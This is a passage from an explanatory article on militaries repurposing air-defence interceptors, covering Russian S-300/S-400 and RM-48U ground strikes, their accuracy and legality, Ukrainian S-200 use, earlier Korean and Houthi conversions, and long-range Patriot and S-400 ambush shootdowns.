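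The error is much larger if the crew stops steering the missile early. Without air resistance, an object launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands *v*² sin 2*θ*/*g* away, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, a 1 per cent error in speed changes the distance by about 2 per cent, or two kilometres on a 100-kilometre flight. Crews may well stop steering early at the longest ranges. The 5V55 has a range of 75 kilometres against aircraft, so a crew firing it at a town 120 kilometres away is far beyond the distance its steering was designed for.

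In Espreso, Oleksii Levkov of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express put the S-300's effective range for a reasonably accurate ground strike at 25 to 30 kilometres, which would bring the battery within reach of Ukrainian artillery. Crews can instead launch from much farther away, but then they steer the missile only at the start and can target only a town as a whole. He cites 28 July 2022, when launchers in Belarus fired several dozen missiles at the Chernihiv region from more than 112 kilometres away.

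Russian claims are very different. A Russian Telegram channel quoted by Defense Mirror inferred that half of the missiles land within about 20 metres of the aim point, a measure known as circular error probable. It based this figure on a strike near Kupiansk in which a 48N6E missile reportedly destroyed a Ukrainian squad, and credited modern inertial guidance and corrections from GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system. The same article puts the limit of accurate fire at 30 or 40 kilometres and describes missiles launched from farther away as falling near the approximate location of the target.

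One strike can't establish a missile's circular error probable (CEP). If errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a normal distribution, the chance that a missile lands within a distance *r* of its aim point is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²). A missile with a CEP of 200 metres would land within 20 metres about once in 145 launches, and a military channel has an incentive to publicise that launch and ignore the rest. A fragmentation warhead can also kill soldiers in the open without landing very close to them.

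Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different missiles. Satellite corrections do not get worse with distance, so a missile with a working receiver could be much more accurate at 150 kilometres than one without. But Kim said the missiles that hit Mykolaiv were fitted with GPS and were still inaccurate. EMPR found no verified public figure for the circular error probable of any of these strikes. Outsiders can't calculate one from craters alone, because only the Russian crews know where they were aiming.

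### Shortage, surplus or convenience

In July 2022, British defence intelligence linked Russia's growing use of air-defence missiles against ground targets to critical shortages, according to Ukrainska Pravda. After the attack on the Zaporizhzhia convoy, it said in an assessment reproduced by Kyiv Post that a lack of munitions, particularly longer-range precision missiles, had "almost certainly" driven the choice of weapon. It also described Russia's interceptors as a limited, high-value stock needed to shoot down modern aircraft and missiles.

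In Forces News' *Why is Russia using surface-to-air missiles to hit ground targets?*, Sidharth Kaushal, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, called it "premature" to argue that Russia was running short of precision missiles. He suggested that the targets might not have been worth one, or that a local commander might have needed a strike quickly and had an S-300 battery in the best position. The War Zone also argued that an S-300 can be quicker to use, since a cruise missile may have to come from much farther away, flies more slowly and takes longer to prepare.

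The War Zone also suggested that Russia had a surplus of ageing S-300 missiles and would rather fire them at fixed targets than rely on them for air defence. Defense Mirror says one attraction of firing old missiles is that it avoids paying to dispose of them later. It adds that S-300 crews had less to do as the Ukrainian air force weakened.

Convenience better explains single shots at targets near the front than the attacks on Mykolaiv, where Russia fired salvos of six to 12 missiles repeatedly for weeks, which look planned. Russia had not run out of guided missiles either, since on 26 July it fired six Kh-59s at the same region as the S-300s. It may still have had too few to use them on every target.

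Separating the two types of interceptor narrows the disagreement over whether they were scarce or plentiful. Russia was replacing the systems that fired the old 5V55, so firing one at a city did little to weaken its air defences. The 48N6DM that reached Kyiv was a modern missile that those defences could have used, so a surplus of old stock can't explain its use. Russia probably chose it for its range, as no 5V55 could have flown 200 kilometres.

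The most convincing explanation for most of the strikes is that Russia had few enough precision missiles to save them for important targets, and a surplus of old interceptors that were a cheap substitute and that crews already knew how to fire. The strikes seem to have been more than a way to cover a temporary gap, since they were still going on in October 2024 and Russia later set up a production line to rebuild retired interceptors for the purpose.

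### Ukraine's S-200s

Ukraine appears to have repurposed an even older interceptor, the S-200, for offensive strikes. The system entered Soviet service in the late 1960s to defend cities and bases against high-flying bombers. Its missile is almost 11 metres long, carries a warhead of about 218 kilograms and has a range of about 300 kilometres against aircraft. Ukraine had reportedly retired the system by 2013.

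The best evidence is surveillance footage from July 2023 of a missile diving almost vertically onto a sawmill in Bytosh, in Russia's Bryansk region. The missile looked very much like an S-200, according to The War Zone's *Is Ukraine Using Old S-200 SAMs In The Land-Attack Role?*. On the same day, Russia's defence ministry claimed its forces had destroyed three S-200s aimed at the Kerch Bridge, which connects Russia to occupied Crimea, and two more over the Rostov and Kaluga regions. It said electronic warfare had stopped another two.

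An S-200 fired at an aircraft could also have strayed and come down in Bytosh. One strayed in October 2001, when a Ukrainian crew accidentally shot down a Russian airliner over the Black Sea during an exercise. Seven missiles in one day would be hard to explain as accidents, but that number comes only from Russia.

The War Zone doubted that the original guidance could hit anything smaller than a large area, so a serious attempt to hit a bridge would imply a major modification, perhaps satellite navigation. The Russian claim about electronic warfare, if true, also suggests a modification, because jammers can interfere with radio updates or satellite signals but not with a missile that uses inertial guidance alone.

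Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, also ordered his forces to find the places where Ukraine stored and launched S-200s and to plan pre-emptive strikes on them, according to the state news agency Sputnik. Ukraine later used S-200s against aircraft as well, so Russian planners could not have known whether the missiles at a storage site were meant for aircraft or ground targets.

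### What the law of war requires

The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not forbid an army to fire an interceptor at the ground, and it sets no minimum accuracy. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2023) summarises the definition in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, if they use a weapon or method that they cannot direct at one, or if they cannot limit its effects as the law requires. An attack with an accurate weapon can still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

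Whether an S-300 meets the test therefore depends on the target and the distance. If the target is a military headquarters with a radius of 30 metres in the middle of a city, a missile with a circular error probable of 20 metres has a 79 per cent chance of hitting it. If the circular error probable is 200 metres, the crew needs about 44 missiles (the square of 200/30) for an even chance of at least one hit, and about 22 of them will land more than 200 metres away. Firing the same missile at a large airfield in open country might be lawful.

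Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is not civilian and choosing weapons that limit harm to civilians. A shortage of precision missiles could affect which weapons are feasible, but it does not excuse an indiscriminate attack, because the prohibition on such attacks has no exception for an army that lacks better weapons. The same rules apply to Ukraine, and a sawmill is a civilian object unless the army uses it.

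In its 2023 report, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine named four types of weapon whose use in populated areas had led to indiscriminate attacks: unguided bombs, cluster munitions, multiple rocket launchers, and the Kh-22 and Kh-32 anti-ship missiles, which have proved inaccurate against targets on land. The S-300 was not on the list, although, like the Kh-22, it has a seeker suited to a different kind of target.

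A year later the commission examined the attack on Sloviansk. From photographs of the remnants and other evidence, it determined that the weapon was likely a 5V55, that Russian forces likely committed the attack, and that the attack was likely indiscriminate. The commission was more certain that Russian forces were responsible for an attack on a warehouse in Kryvyi Rih two months later. Both armies have S-300s, but the likely weapon in Kryvyi Rih was a Kh-101 cruise missile, which Ukraine was not known to possess.

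Responsibility is easier to deny when both sides use the same missile, since a 5V55 found in a Ukrainian street could in principle be a Ukrainian interceptor that missed its target. Russia's defence ministry gave a similar explanation after a strike damaged the Transfiguration Cathedral in Odesa in July 2023, blaming a falling Ukrainian anti-aircraft missile. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that the weapon was probably an Onyx, an anti-ship missile that only Russia was known to have. Russian officials did not answer any of the commission's 23 written requests for meetings, access and information.

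## The RM-48U, a ballistic missile made from old interceptors

The RM-48U was originally a target for air-defence crews practising against ballistic missiles. Such targets must be fast, and old interceptors are a cheap way to provide them. Russian factories rebuilt 5V55 and 48N6 missiles that had reached the end of their service lives, and crews fired them from S-300 and S-400 launchers. In 2026 pieces of RM-48Us began to turn up in the wreckage of Russian attacks, and Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was making hundreds a year to hit targets on the ground.

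### From practice target to strike missile

On the night of 20 January 2026, Russia attacked Ukraine with 34 missiles and 339 drones, and some of the debris was marked "RM-48U". *Claims Swirl Around Use Of New Russian Missiles To Strike Ukraine* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency called this the first use of the missile in the full-scale war and estimated that Russia had about 400 of them.

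At that point it was unclear whether the missile carried a warhead. It could have been a decoy, flying alongside armed missiles to draw the defenders' fire. Alexander Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst, assumed that Russia had added warheads because it was short of Iskanders, its standard short-range ballistic missiles. Newdick thought the RM-48U would be a poor substitute because its accuracy was probably low and its range, by Kovalenko's estimate, was 120 kilometres at most.

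Defence Intelligence also changed how it described the missile. In January, when the agency estimated the cost of a Russian attack, it called RM-48Us training missiles. By June it was listing "RM-48U strike missiles" for use against ground targets. EMPR suggests that Russia may have more than one version, some armed and some not, and points out that the January wreckage need not have come from the first attack. In July, explosives experts recovered the warhead of an S-400 missile in Kyiv's Darnytskyi district. The find confirms that Russia was firing armed S-400 missiles at the city, but officials did not specify the type, so it could have been a standard interceptor.

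In October a Russian military Telegram channel shared images of a crater that it attributed to a missile based on the RM-48U. Lenta.ru's *Бьющие по Киеву РМ-48У назвали хорошим решением* (2026) reports that the channel called such missiles a good solution that drew on experience from the S-300 strikes, but thought they needed further work.

### What Defence Intelligence found

Defence Intelligence published the fullest description of the missile on 10 September 2026. The agency called it a ballistic "Frankenstein" because its parts come from several interceptors, as NV's *Ballistic ‘Frankenstein’* (2026) reported. The motor is from the 48N6DM, the type that reached Kyiv in January 2023. The tail is from an export version of the 48N6, and the instrument section combines parts of that missile with parts of the 9M96, another S-400 interceptor. The 199-kilogram warhead is somewhat heavier than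 those usually listed for the 48N6, but it still works mainly by fragmentation, scattering metal cubes.

Guidance has changed more. According to Defence Intelligence, the RM-48U comes in two versions, and Russia has formed a separate kind of unit to fire each. A "Special Tactical Missile Group" fires missiles that a ground radar steers by radio, so the radar horizon limits their range. A "Special Operational Missile Group" fires missiles that steer themselves with inertial guidance and a satellite receiver. Russian forces mostly use the satellite-guided version because it doesn't depend on the radar.

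Defence Intelligence gives a range of up to 400 kilometres and a speed of Mach 4 to Mach 6. These figures are consistent, since the distance formula used for the S-300 gives a maximum of about 190 kilometres at Mach 4 and 420 kilometres at Mach 6. Earlier estimates were much lower. In June, Euromaidan Press' *Russia more than doubles production of converted SAMs* put the range at no more than half the Iskander's 500 kilometres. Kovalenko's estimate of 120 kilometres may describe the radio-guided version, but a missile fired at Kyiv from Russia's Bryansk region has to fly about 200 kilometres.

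A 400-kilometre flight on such an arc lasts nearly five minutes and rises to about 100 kilometres, where the air is far too thin for fins to steer. In that time, the accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared from the earlier example would put an inertially guided missile about 400 metres off course. Satellite navigation can correct most of this if the receiver works through Ukrainian jamming and the missile can still turn on its way down. Nobody has published a reliable circular error probable for the RM-48U. Murdoch (2026) still described the missile as inaccurate in *Russia is using inaccurate missiles that can miss by hundreds of meters*, published in September, after the satellite-guided version had become known.

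Russia has apparently held another missile to a stricter standard of accuracy. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, said in an interview that Russia stopped making the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from aircraft, in April, partly because it missed by 30 metres or more (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals Russian missile production figures 'exceeding monthly targets'*). He said an effective missile should miss by no more than five to seven metres. If he is right about the Kinzhal, Russia dropped it partly for poor accuracy while expanding production of the RM-48U, which is probably less accurate, so accuracy can't be the main reason for building the RM-48U.

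### A production line

When Russia fired S-400 missiles at Kyiv in January 2023, Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat attributed it to a shortage, saying Russia had fewer than 100 Iskanders left, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians lack ballistic missiles, they will use S-300 and S-400 more frequently* (2023). By 2026, Russia was making 55 to 60 Iskanders a month, as well as RM-48Us. Defence Intelligence said that Russia produced more than 200 RM-48Us in 2025, planned more than 480 for 2026, and was making up to 50 a month. Romanenko (2026) obtained these figures from the agency in June for *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month*.

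In July the agency gave a lower rate of 40 a month, which would be 480 a year. It also estimated that Russia had more than 400 RM-48Us in stock, compared with just over 100 of the main Iskander type, according to NV's *Ukrainian intelligence data reveals drop in monthly Russian missile manufacturing* (2026).

In a separate statement to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Defence Intelligence said Russia fired an average of 15 RM-48Us a month from January to June and then 46 in the first 20 days of July. It said launches increased because Russia has a large stock of the missiles and they cost less than Iskanders. Defense Express reported the statement in August in *russia Has Up to 17 S-400 Launchers Adapted to Fire RM-48U Missiles*.

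These estimates are rough. If Russia began the year with 400 missiles, made 40 a month for six months and fired about 136 by 20 July, it would have had about 500 left. "More than 400" is compatible with that, but the estimated stock hardly changed in half a year of rising production, so at least one of the estimates may be out of date. All of them come from Ukrainian intelligence, at a time when Ukraine was asking its allies for more interceptors.

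At least 63 Russian enterprises help make the RM-48U and its main components, according to Defence Intelligence data in Militarnyi's *RM-48U for the S-400 Carries a 199-kg Warhead* (2026). They include producers of explosives, propellant and satellite receivers, so the programme involves more than refurbishing expired missiles. The main manufacturer is Almaz-Antey, which also makes the S-400. Investigators identified 117 foreign electronic components in the missile, 95 of them from American manufacturers. Russia's supply of retired interceptors will eventually run down, but because these enterprises make so many new parts, production could probably continue for longer than the old stock alone would allow.

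### What it costs Russia's own air defence

Losing expired interceptors, like losing the old 5V55s, does little harm to Russia's air defences, but building the RM-48U takes up resources that those defences need. Defense Express names Avangard, a Moscow factory, as one of the RM-48U's producers. Avangard also makes 48N6 interceptors, so work on one missile may delay the other.

Using the RM-48U also takes launchers away from air defence. Defence Intelligence counted up to 17 specially modified S-400 launchers in five units in the Bryansk and Rostov regions. An S-400 launcher normally carries four of these large missiles, so 17 could fire 68 before reloading, far more than Russia appears to have used in any single attack. Two S-400 battalions have roughly 17 launchers, so the loss is modest for a country with dozens of battalions. Because the missiles are guided by satellite, the S-400's guidance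 radars remain free for their usual work.

The loss could matter more if Russian cities came under heavier attack. Ukraine is developing ballistic missiles that could reach Moscow, about 500 kilometres from the border. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new ballistic missiles would make Russia choose* (2026) argues that Russia might then have to return its best S-400 batteries to air defence, which would give Ukrainian cities some relief. Russia has converted only a small number of launchers, so the relief would probably be limited unless it also ran short of interceptors or factory capacity.

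### The attacks of summer 2026

On the night of 2 June, Russia fired 33 ballistic missiles at Ukraine, a record at the time. The attack, which also involved other weapons, killed 23 people, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Ukrainian Telegram channel, Colonel GSh, predicted that about half of the 33 would turn out to be RM-48Us, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Doubles Production of RM-48U Missiles for Strikes on Ground Targets* (2026). That would be about 16 in one night, more than Defence Intelligence's monthly average. Both figures could be right if Russia saved the missiles for a few large attacks.

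EMPR gives the air force's counts for four later attacks, all aimed mainly at Kyiv or the area around it. The January attack, reported by Newdick, is included for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Iskander and S-300/S-400 missiles launched | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 18 | 14 |
| 2 July | 24 | 4 |
| 6 July | 23 | 0 |
| 1 August | 27 | 1 |
| 5 August | 24 | 0 |

In the four summer attacks, Ukraine stopped five of 98 missiles. At least 17 people died in and around Kyiv, apparently in the 5 August attack, according to SBS's *Ukraine pleads for interceptors after Russian missile attack kills at least 17*.

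None of these counts separates RM-48Us from Iskanders. The air force reported them together as "Iskander-M/S-400", a category that could also include standard S-400 interceptors. In a report dated 19 July, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counted 107 ballistic missiles since the start of the month, as NV noted. If these included the 46 RM-48Us that Defence Intelligence reported for the first 20 days of July, RM-48Us made up about two-fifths of the total. This estimate is rough because the dates don't match exactly and the two organisations may have counted differently.

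Official categories have also changed between reports. Skibitskyi's July total of 198 missiles combined Iskanders, RM-48Us and Zircons, which are hypersonic anti-ship missiles. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) lists eight interceptions under "Iskander-M/KN-23", a category that pairs the Iskander with a North Korean missile and doesn't mention the S-400. Anyone comparing interception rates across months has to check which missiles each total includes.

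Even so, the decline is too large to be explained by how the missiles were labelled. Ukraine intercepted 40 per cent of ballistic missiles in June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026). In September, October and most of November, it stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The air force no longer disclosed how many Russia had launched, but the research group OSINT Frontline Data Lab estimated 331, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Russia's attacks still included S-400 missiles on 7 November, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026).

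### Why an inaccurate missile uses up good interceptors

Ukraine's only air defences that can stop a ballistic missile are Patriot and, according to EMPR, the Franco-Italian SAMP/T, and it is short of interceptors for both. On radar, an RM-48U looks much like an Iskander, a fast object on a ballistic arc, and by the time a crew could tell whether it carries a warhead, it is too late to act. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Euromaidan Press that the missiles force Ukrainian crews "to either ignore them and risk civilian casualties" or fire scarce interceptors at them.

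An idealised battery with 12 interceptors that never miss can stop 12 Iskanders. If 12 RM-48Us arrive at the same time as decoys and the crew cannot tell the two types apart, it can engage only half of the 24 missiles, and on average six Iskanders get through. The result is the same even if the RM-48Us are too inaccurate to hit a particular building or carry no explosive.

Radars can estimate where a missile on a ballistic arc will land, so a crew could save interceptors by letting through any missile heading for open fields. Poor accuracy therefore sometimes helps the defender. But a missile aimed at the middle of Kyiv will still land in the city if it misses by 400 metres, and its fragments can kill people there.

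Production figures make the exchange look worse for the defenders. The United States makes about 550 of the latest PAC-3 interceptors a year, according to Euromaidan Press. Firing one at each RM-48U that Russia planned to build in 2026 would use 480 of them, and crews often fire two at a ballistic missile to improve the chance of a hit. Ukraine gets only a small part of the American output. Zelenskyy said in the autumn that it was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month. Russia could make 40 RM-48Us in the same time.

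A shortage of interceptors makes the RM-48U useful as a decoy, but only while the defender has some left to waste. By November the Pentagon was delaying the delivery of about 60 Patriot missiles, and some launchers were empty, according to Financial Times reporting that NV summarised. An unarmed RM-48U achieves very little against an empty launcher, because the Iskanders fired alongside it would have got through anyway. An armed one still adds a 199-kilogram warhead to the attack, so the warhead matters more as interceptors run out.

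### Earlier rebuilds in South Korea and Yemen

Other armed forces had already turned interceptors into ballistic missiles, usually because they had nothing better. South Korea started from the Nike Hercules, a large American interceptor that its forces already operated and that could also attack ground targets. In 1978 it tested the Baekgom, a ballistic missile that looked very much like the Nike Hercules. The Baekgom's successor, the Hyunmoo-1, had a range of about 180 kilometres and used inertial guidance, so it did not need the ground radar. South Korea built these as new missiles based on a familiar design, and the work helped start its own missile industry. Russia already had such an industry and a more accurate ballistic missile, so the RM-48U mainly gave it more missiles to fire.

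Like Russia, Yemen's Houthis had a stock of ageing interceptors. They had taken over much of the Yemeni army's arsenal, including the S-75, a Soviet missile that NATO calls the SA-2. Iraq had earlier used S-75 engines in a ballistic missile, but the Houthis converted the whole interceptor. They unveiled the converted missile, the Qaher-1, in December 2015, with a claimed range of about 250 kilometres and a warhead of roughly 200 kilograms, and fired it at targets in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia relied on Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles from Yemen, so its crews were firing modern interceptors at converted Soviet ones a decade before Ukrainian crews had to.

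## Shooting down aircraft deep inside the other side's airspace

A Patriot crew that shoots down a bomber over Russia is using its missile as the designers intended. This differs from ordinary air defence in where the crew puts the launcher and who chooses when to fight. Ukrainian crews have hunted aircraft this way since at least May 2023, and Russia and India both claim long-range kills with the S-400.

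### Bryansk, 13 May 2023

On 13 May 2023 Russia lost a Su-34 fighter-bomber, a Su-35 fighter and at least two Mi-8 helicopters over its own Bryansk region, which borders northern Ukraine. Civilians filmed the crashes. The Su-34 came down 13 to 16 kilometres from the border, according to 19FortyFive's *Did Ukraine's Air Defenses Just Go on the Offense Over Russia's Skies?* (2023). The two helicopters fell about 30 kilometres farther on, one of them on the outskirts of the town of Klintsy, where it injured a civilian and damaged five houses. All nine people aboard the four aircraft reportedly died.

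Russia's defence ministry did not comment, but semi-official Russian military bloggers confirmed the four losses. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force spokesman, said Russian air defences had hit their own aircraft. He dismissed the idea that Ukraine had used donated missile systems on Russian soil and said Russia had probably lost a third helicopter, according to *A black day for Russia's air force*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. OSW thought the most likely causes were friendly fire or Ukrainian long-range missiles fired from right beside the border.

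RBC-Ukraine's *'I call it Bryansk massacre'* reports that Russian authorities searched Klintsy for saboteurs. Infiltrators with shoulder-fired missiles could in principle have shot down the aircraft, but those missiles reach only three to six kilometres, so several teams would have needed to know the flight paths in advance. Friendly fire was also possible, since Ukrainian drone raids had made Russian crews nervous, but 19FortyFive suggested that four such mistakes in a row were unlikely.

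Ukraine's account then changed in stages. On 3 July the air force released a video of a Patriot vehicle decorated with silhouettes of two jets and three helicopters, all dated 13 May. On 27 November Ihnat confirmed that Patriot units had destroyed five aircraft in five minutes. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, lists the helicopters as two Mi-8MTPR-1s, which carry powerful radar jammers, and one ordinary Mi-8.

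The War Zone's *Aircraft Downed Inside Russia By Patriot System* described the claim as increasingly likely but noted that no other source had verified it. One helicopter had reportedly been about 260 kilometres from Kyiv, where Ukraine kept most of its Patriot equipment. David Shank, a former commandant of the US Army's air defence school, doubted that a missile fired from Kyiv would have hit it and suggested that Ukraine had moved launchers forward. That would have put the aircraft within range, because the wrecks lay no more than 50 kilometres inside Russia and the PAC-2 can reach aircraft 150 to 160 kilometres away.

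Colonel Rosanna Clemente, a US Army air defence officer, offered some support for this in 2024. She said Ukrainian Patriot crews had begun ambushing Russian Su-27s along the border about a month after their training in Poland in April 2023. The Su-34 and Su-35 both belong to the Su-27 family.

### How the ambush probably worked

By early 2023 Russian pilots had largely stopped crossing the front. Instead they dropped glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and navigation. These fly 40 to 70 kilometres when released from an altitude above 10 kilometres. Andrey Gorbachevsky, a radar engineer, started from these tactics when he reconstructed the ambush for Novaya Gazeta Europe. His version is informed guesswork because neither side had published details.

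He supposed that Ukraine let Russian reconnaissance find one or two Buks, older air-defence systems with a range of 45 to 50 kilometres. Crews rarely put a Buk closer than 20 kilometres to the front, so Russian planners could assume that aircraft more than 30 kilometres beyond the front were safe. In his account, they sent the two jamming helicopters to about 40 kilometres from the front to jam the Buks' radars while the Su-34 came closer to release its bombs and the Su-35 guarded it. Ukraine had also hidden a long-range battery nearby with its radar off.

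A jammer transmits constantly, so a receiver on the ground can find its direction without transmitting. With bearings from two places, such as the battery and a missile in flight, the crew can work out the jammer's distance. In Gorbachevsky's version, the hidden battery first fired at the helicopters by tracking their jamming. Once the helicopters fell, the Buk radars could detect the two jets, and the battery attacked those as well. He used an S-300 in his example and thought a Patriot would have worked much the same way.

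19FortyFive outlined a simpler method that does not depend on the jamming. The hidden crew uses data from search radars far to the rear to know roughly where to look. It switches on its own radar when the aircraft are too close to escape, finds them and fires within 30 to 60 seconds. The article adds that a Patriot crew could then turn the radar off, because PAC-2 missiles have their own seekers. This is doubtful, because the PAC-2's seeker still needs the ground radar's beam when the missile nears its target.

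The helicopters could not have jammed the radar from below its horizon, because the jamming would not have reached it. By the formula used for the SM-1, a radar with its antenna 5 metres above the ground can detect a helicopter 70 kilometres away only if the helicopter is flying above about 220 metres.

An ambush also needs a battery that can leave quickly after revealing its position. Germany's Patriots are mounted on trucks, and Clemente described how German instructors in Poland woke the Ukrainian crew in the middle of the night, had it move to a new site for a simulated air battle and then made it move again.

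It is unclear how much the ambush reduced Russian bombing. Gorbachevsky predicted that Russia would have to cut its use of glide bombs drastically. The pause in Russian flights that Ihnat described was over the Black Sea, after a Patriot near Odesa had shot down another Su-35. The War Zone's *U.S. Army Officer Confirms Russian A-50 Radar Jet Was Shot Down* (2024) credits the ambushes with pushing Russian aircraft back and weakening their glide-bomb attacks. None of these sources gave the number of flights before and after. In June 2024 Russian aircraft were still releasing glide bombs from inside Russian airspace, so any effect the Bryansk ambush had on bombing did not last.

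### How much foreign sky a battery covers

Suppose the owner of the Lapwing, the imaginary interceptor with a range of 150 kilometres, puts a battery 20 kilometres behind a straight border. Its missiles can reach 130 kilometres into the neighbour's airspace. The area they cover there is the part of a circle beyond a straight line:

*A* = *R*² arccos(*d*/*R*) − *d*√(*R*² − *d*²)

Here *R* is the missile's range, *d* is the distance from the battery to the border, and the angle is in radians. For *R* = 150 km and *d* = 20 km, the area is about 29,000 square kilometres, which is nearly the size of Belgium and 42 per cent of the full circle. A system with a 20-kilometre range in the same place covers no foreign airspace. Moving the Lapwing battery back from the border reduces the area proportionally faster than it reduces the reach.

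| Battery's distance behind the border | Reach across the border | Foreign airspace covered | Share of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 130 km | 29,000 km² | 42% |
| 50 km | 100 km | 21,000 km² | 29% |
| 100 km | 50 km | 7,700 km² | 11% |
| 150 km | 0 km | 0 km² | 0% |

These areas apply to aircraft flying fairly high and not trying to escape. At 150 kilometres, the radar cannot detect anything below about 1,200 metres. A pilot who notices the launch can turn back. If the Lapwing averages 1,000 metres per second, it takes 150 seconds to reach its full range, and a jet flying away at 250 metres per second covers 37 kilometres in that time. The crew can count on the missile reaching the jet only if it was within about 112 kilometres at launch. But a pilot who turns back has given up the mission, so even a missile that misses can keep aircraft away.

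The case for calling such a battery defensive is strongest when its targets are aircraft carrying glide bombs. These aircraft can release their bombs without crossing the border, so a defender who is not allowed to shoot across it can only try to hit the bombs. Ihnat justified the Bryansk ambush in these terms, saying that Russian aircraft had been bombing Ukraine's northern regions from there. By this reasoning, shooting down a bomber before it releases its bombs is defensive even if the bomber is still across the border.

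The same battery can threaten aircraft across 29,000 square kilometres of the neighbour's airspace. The neighbour's transport aircraft, trainers and air ambulances can fly there only as long as the battery's crew chooses not to fire. Its fighters would also struggle to operate there, which would make it easier for the battery's owner to send in bombers. Russia's S-400s in Belarus threatened Kyiv in this way in 2022, in support of Russia's invasion.

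The first argument can justify roughly two thirds of the area the Lapwing covers across the border. If a glide bomb flies 60 kilometres and its target lies beside the battery, the bomber can release it 40 kilometres beyond the border. An interceptor needs 60 seconds to cover the 60 kilometres to that point, and the crew may need another 60 to find the bomber and fire. The bomber flies 30 kilometres in those two minutes, so the crew has to begin when it is 70 kilometres across the border. About 10,000 of the 29,000 square kilometres lie deeper than that. A bomb with a longer range would move the limit outward, and a battery farther from the border would have less reach to spare. But an aircraft 120 kilometres inside the neighbour's territory is not about to drop this kind of bomb, so a crew that shoots it down needs a different justification.

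### Radar planes and a heavy bomber

The A-50 is a large Russian radar jet that carries no bombs. It detects low-flying aircraft and missiles from far away, and its crew directs Russian fighters and air-defence batteries. Ukrainian officials say these planes also help direct cruise missile and drone strikes. Russia had only a handful immediately available when one went down over the western Sea of Azov on 14 January 2024, reportedly with 15 people aboard. An Il-22M radio-relay aircraft was damaged the same night and landed in southern Russia. Jennings (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that the commander of Ukraine's armed forces, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, appeared to confirm both attacks the next day.

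Modern War Institute's *AWACS over the Azov* noted that channels friendly to the Kremlin blamed a mistake by Russian air defences. Justin Bronk of RUSI thought the damage to the Il-22M was consistent with a PAC-2, according to RUSI's *Ukraine shoots down £235m Russian spy plane* (2024). The best evidence came in 2024 from Clemente, who said a German-supplied Patriot had shot down the A-50 in a "SAMbush", an ambush using surface-to-air missiles (SAMs). She said the Patriot crew had moved close to the front and was "stretching the very, very edges" of what the missile could do.

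The War Zone estimated the shot at about 160 kilometres, give or take a few dozen. Kyiv Post (2024) puts Patriot's maximum range at the same figure. Robotyne, the part of the front nearest the sea, is about 90 kilometres from the water. A launcher 20 kilometres behind Robotyne could therefore reach at most 50 kilometres over the sea.

A Patriot crew can reduce the danger by firing its launchers remotely and keeping the radar and control station farther back. The Modern War Institute adds that passive sensors, which emit no signals, could have detected the A-50 from its radar emissions. Still, Oleg Katkov, editor of Defense Express, told the German broadcaster DW that bringing a Patriot so close to the front was "more than risky".

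A second A-50 came down on 23 February over Russia's Krasnodar region, even farther from the front, which renewed speculation about friendly fire. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, told The War Zone that the plane was hit by an S-200, an old Soviet interceptor that Ukraine had apparently also fired at ground targets. He said another S-200 brought down a Tu-22M3 bomber that crashed in Russia's Stavropol region in April 2024. Ukrainian military intelligence said the bomber was hit from about 300 kilometres away, roughly the limit of the S-200's range, while Russia's defence ministry blamed a technical fault.

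Shooting down the bomber is easier to call defensive than shooting down the radar planes, because Russia uses Tu-22M3s to launch missiles at Ukraine. But those missiles fly hundreds of kilometres, so a defender will rarely have a battery close enough to hit the aircraft before it fires. Shooting it down afterwards prevents its next attack, as bombing its airfield would.

### Record claims and a case from 2026

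Russia claimed long-range shootdowns earlier in the war. Proto Thema's *Extreme range kill on Ukraine's top fighter was a Su-57* (2022) reported that an S-400 in Belarus shot down a Ukrainian Su-27 over Kyiv from about 150 kilometres in March 2022. The Greek news site also reported that another Su-27 was shot down from 217 kilometres that October, but accounts differed on whether a ground battery or a Russian Su-57 fighter had fired. It gave no independent evidence for either distance.

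Air Chief Marshal Amar Preet Singh, the head of India's air force, said in August 2025 that an Indian S-400 had hit a large aircraft at about 300 kilometres during the short conflict with Pakistan that May. He said the aircraft was either a radar plane or one that gathers electronic signals, and called the hit the longest surface-to-air kill on record. EurAsian Times' *IAF Confirms "World Record" Shootdown Using S-400* noted that he had shared no concrete evidence. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, denied that India had hit any Pakistani aircraft and proposed that both countries open their inventories to independent inspection.

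In early 2026 the Indian air force released a video of an S-400 interception, according to NDTV's *Air Force Showcases "Longest Ever Kill In Military History" By S-400*. It shows a radar detecting a distant target, a launch and a hit, but such footage alone would not establish which aircraft the missile hit or where. The distance of 300 kilometres is physically plausible, because a ground radar can detect an aircraft that far away if it flies above roughly 5,000 metres, as a radar plane normally would. That distance is measured from the launcher, so the aircraft may have been much less than 300 kilometres inside Pakistan.

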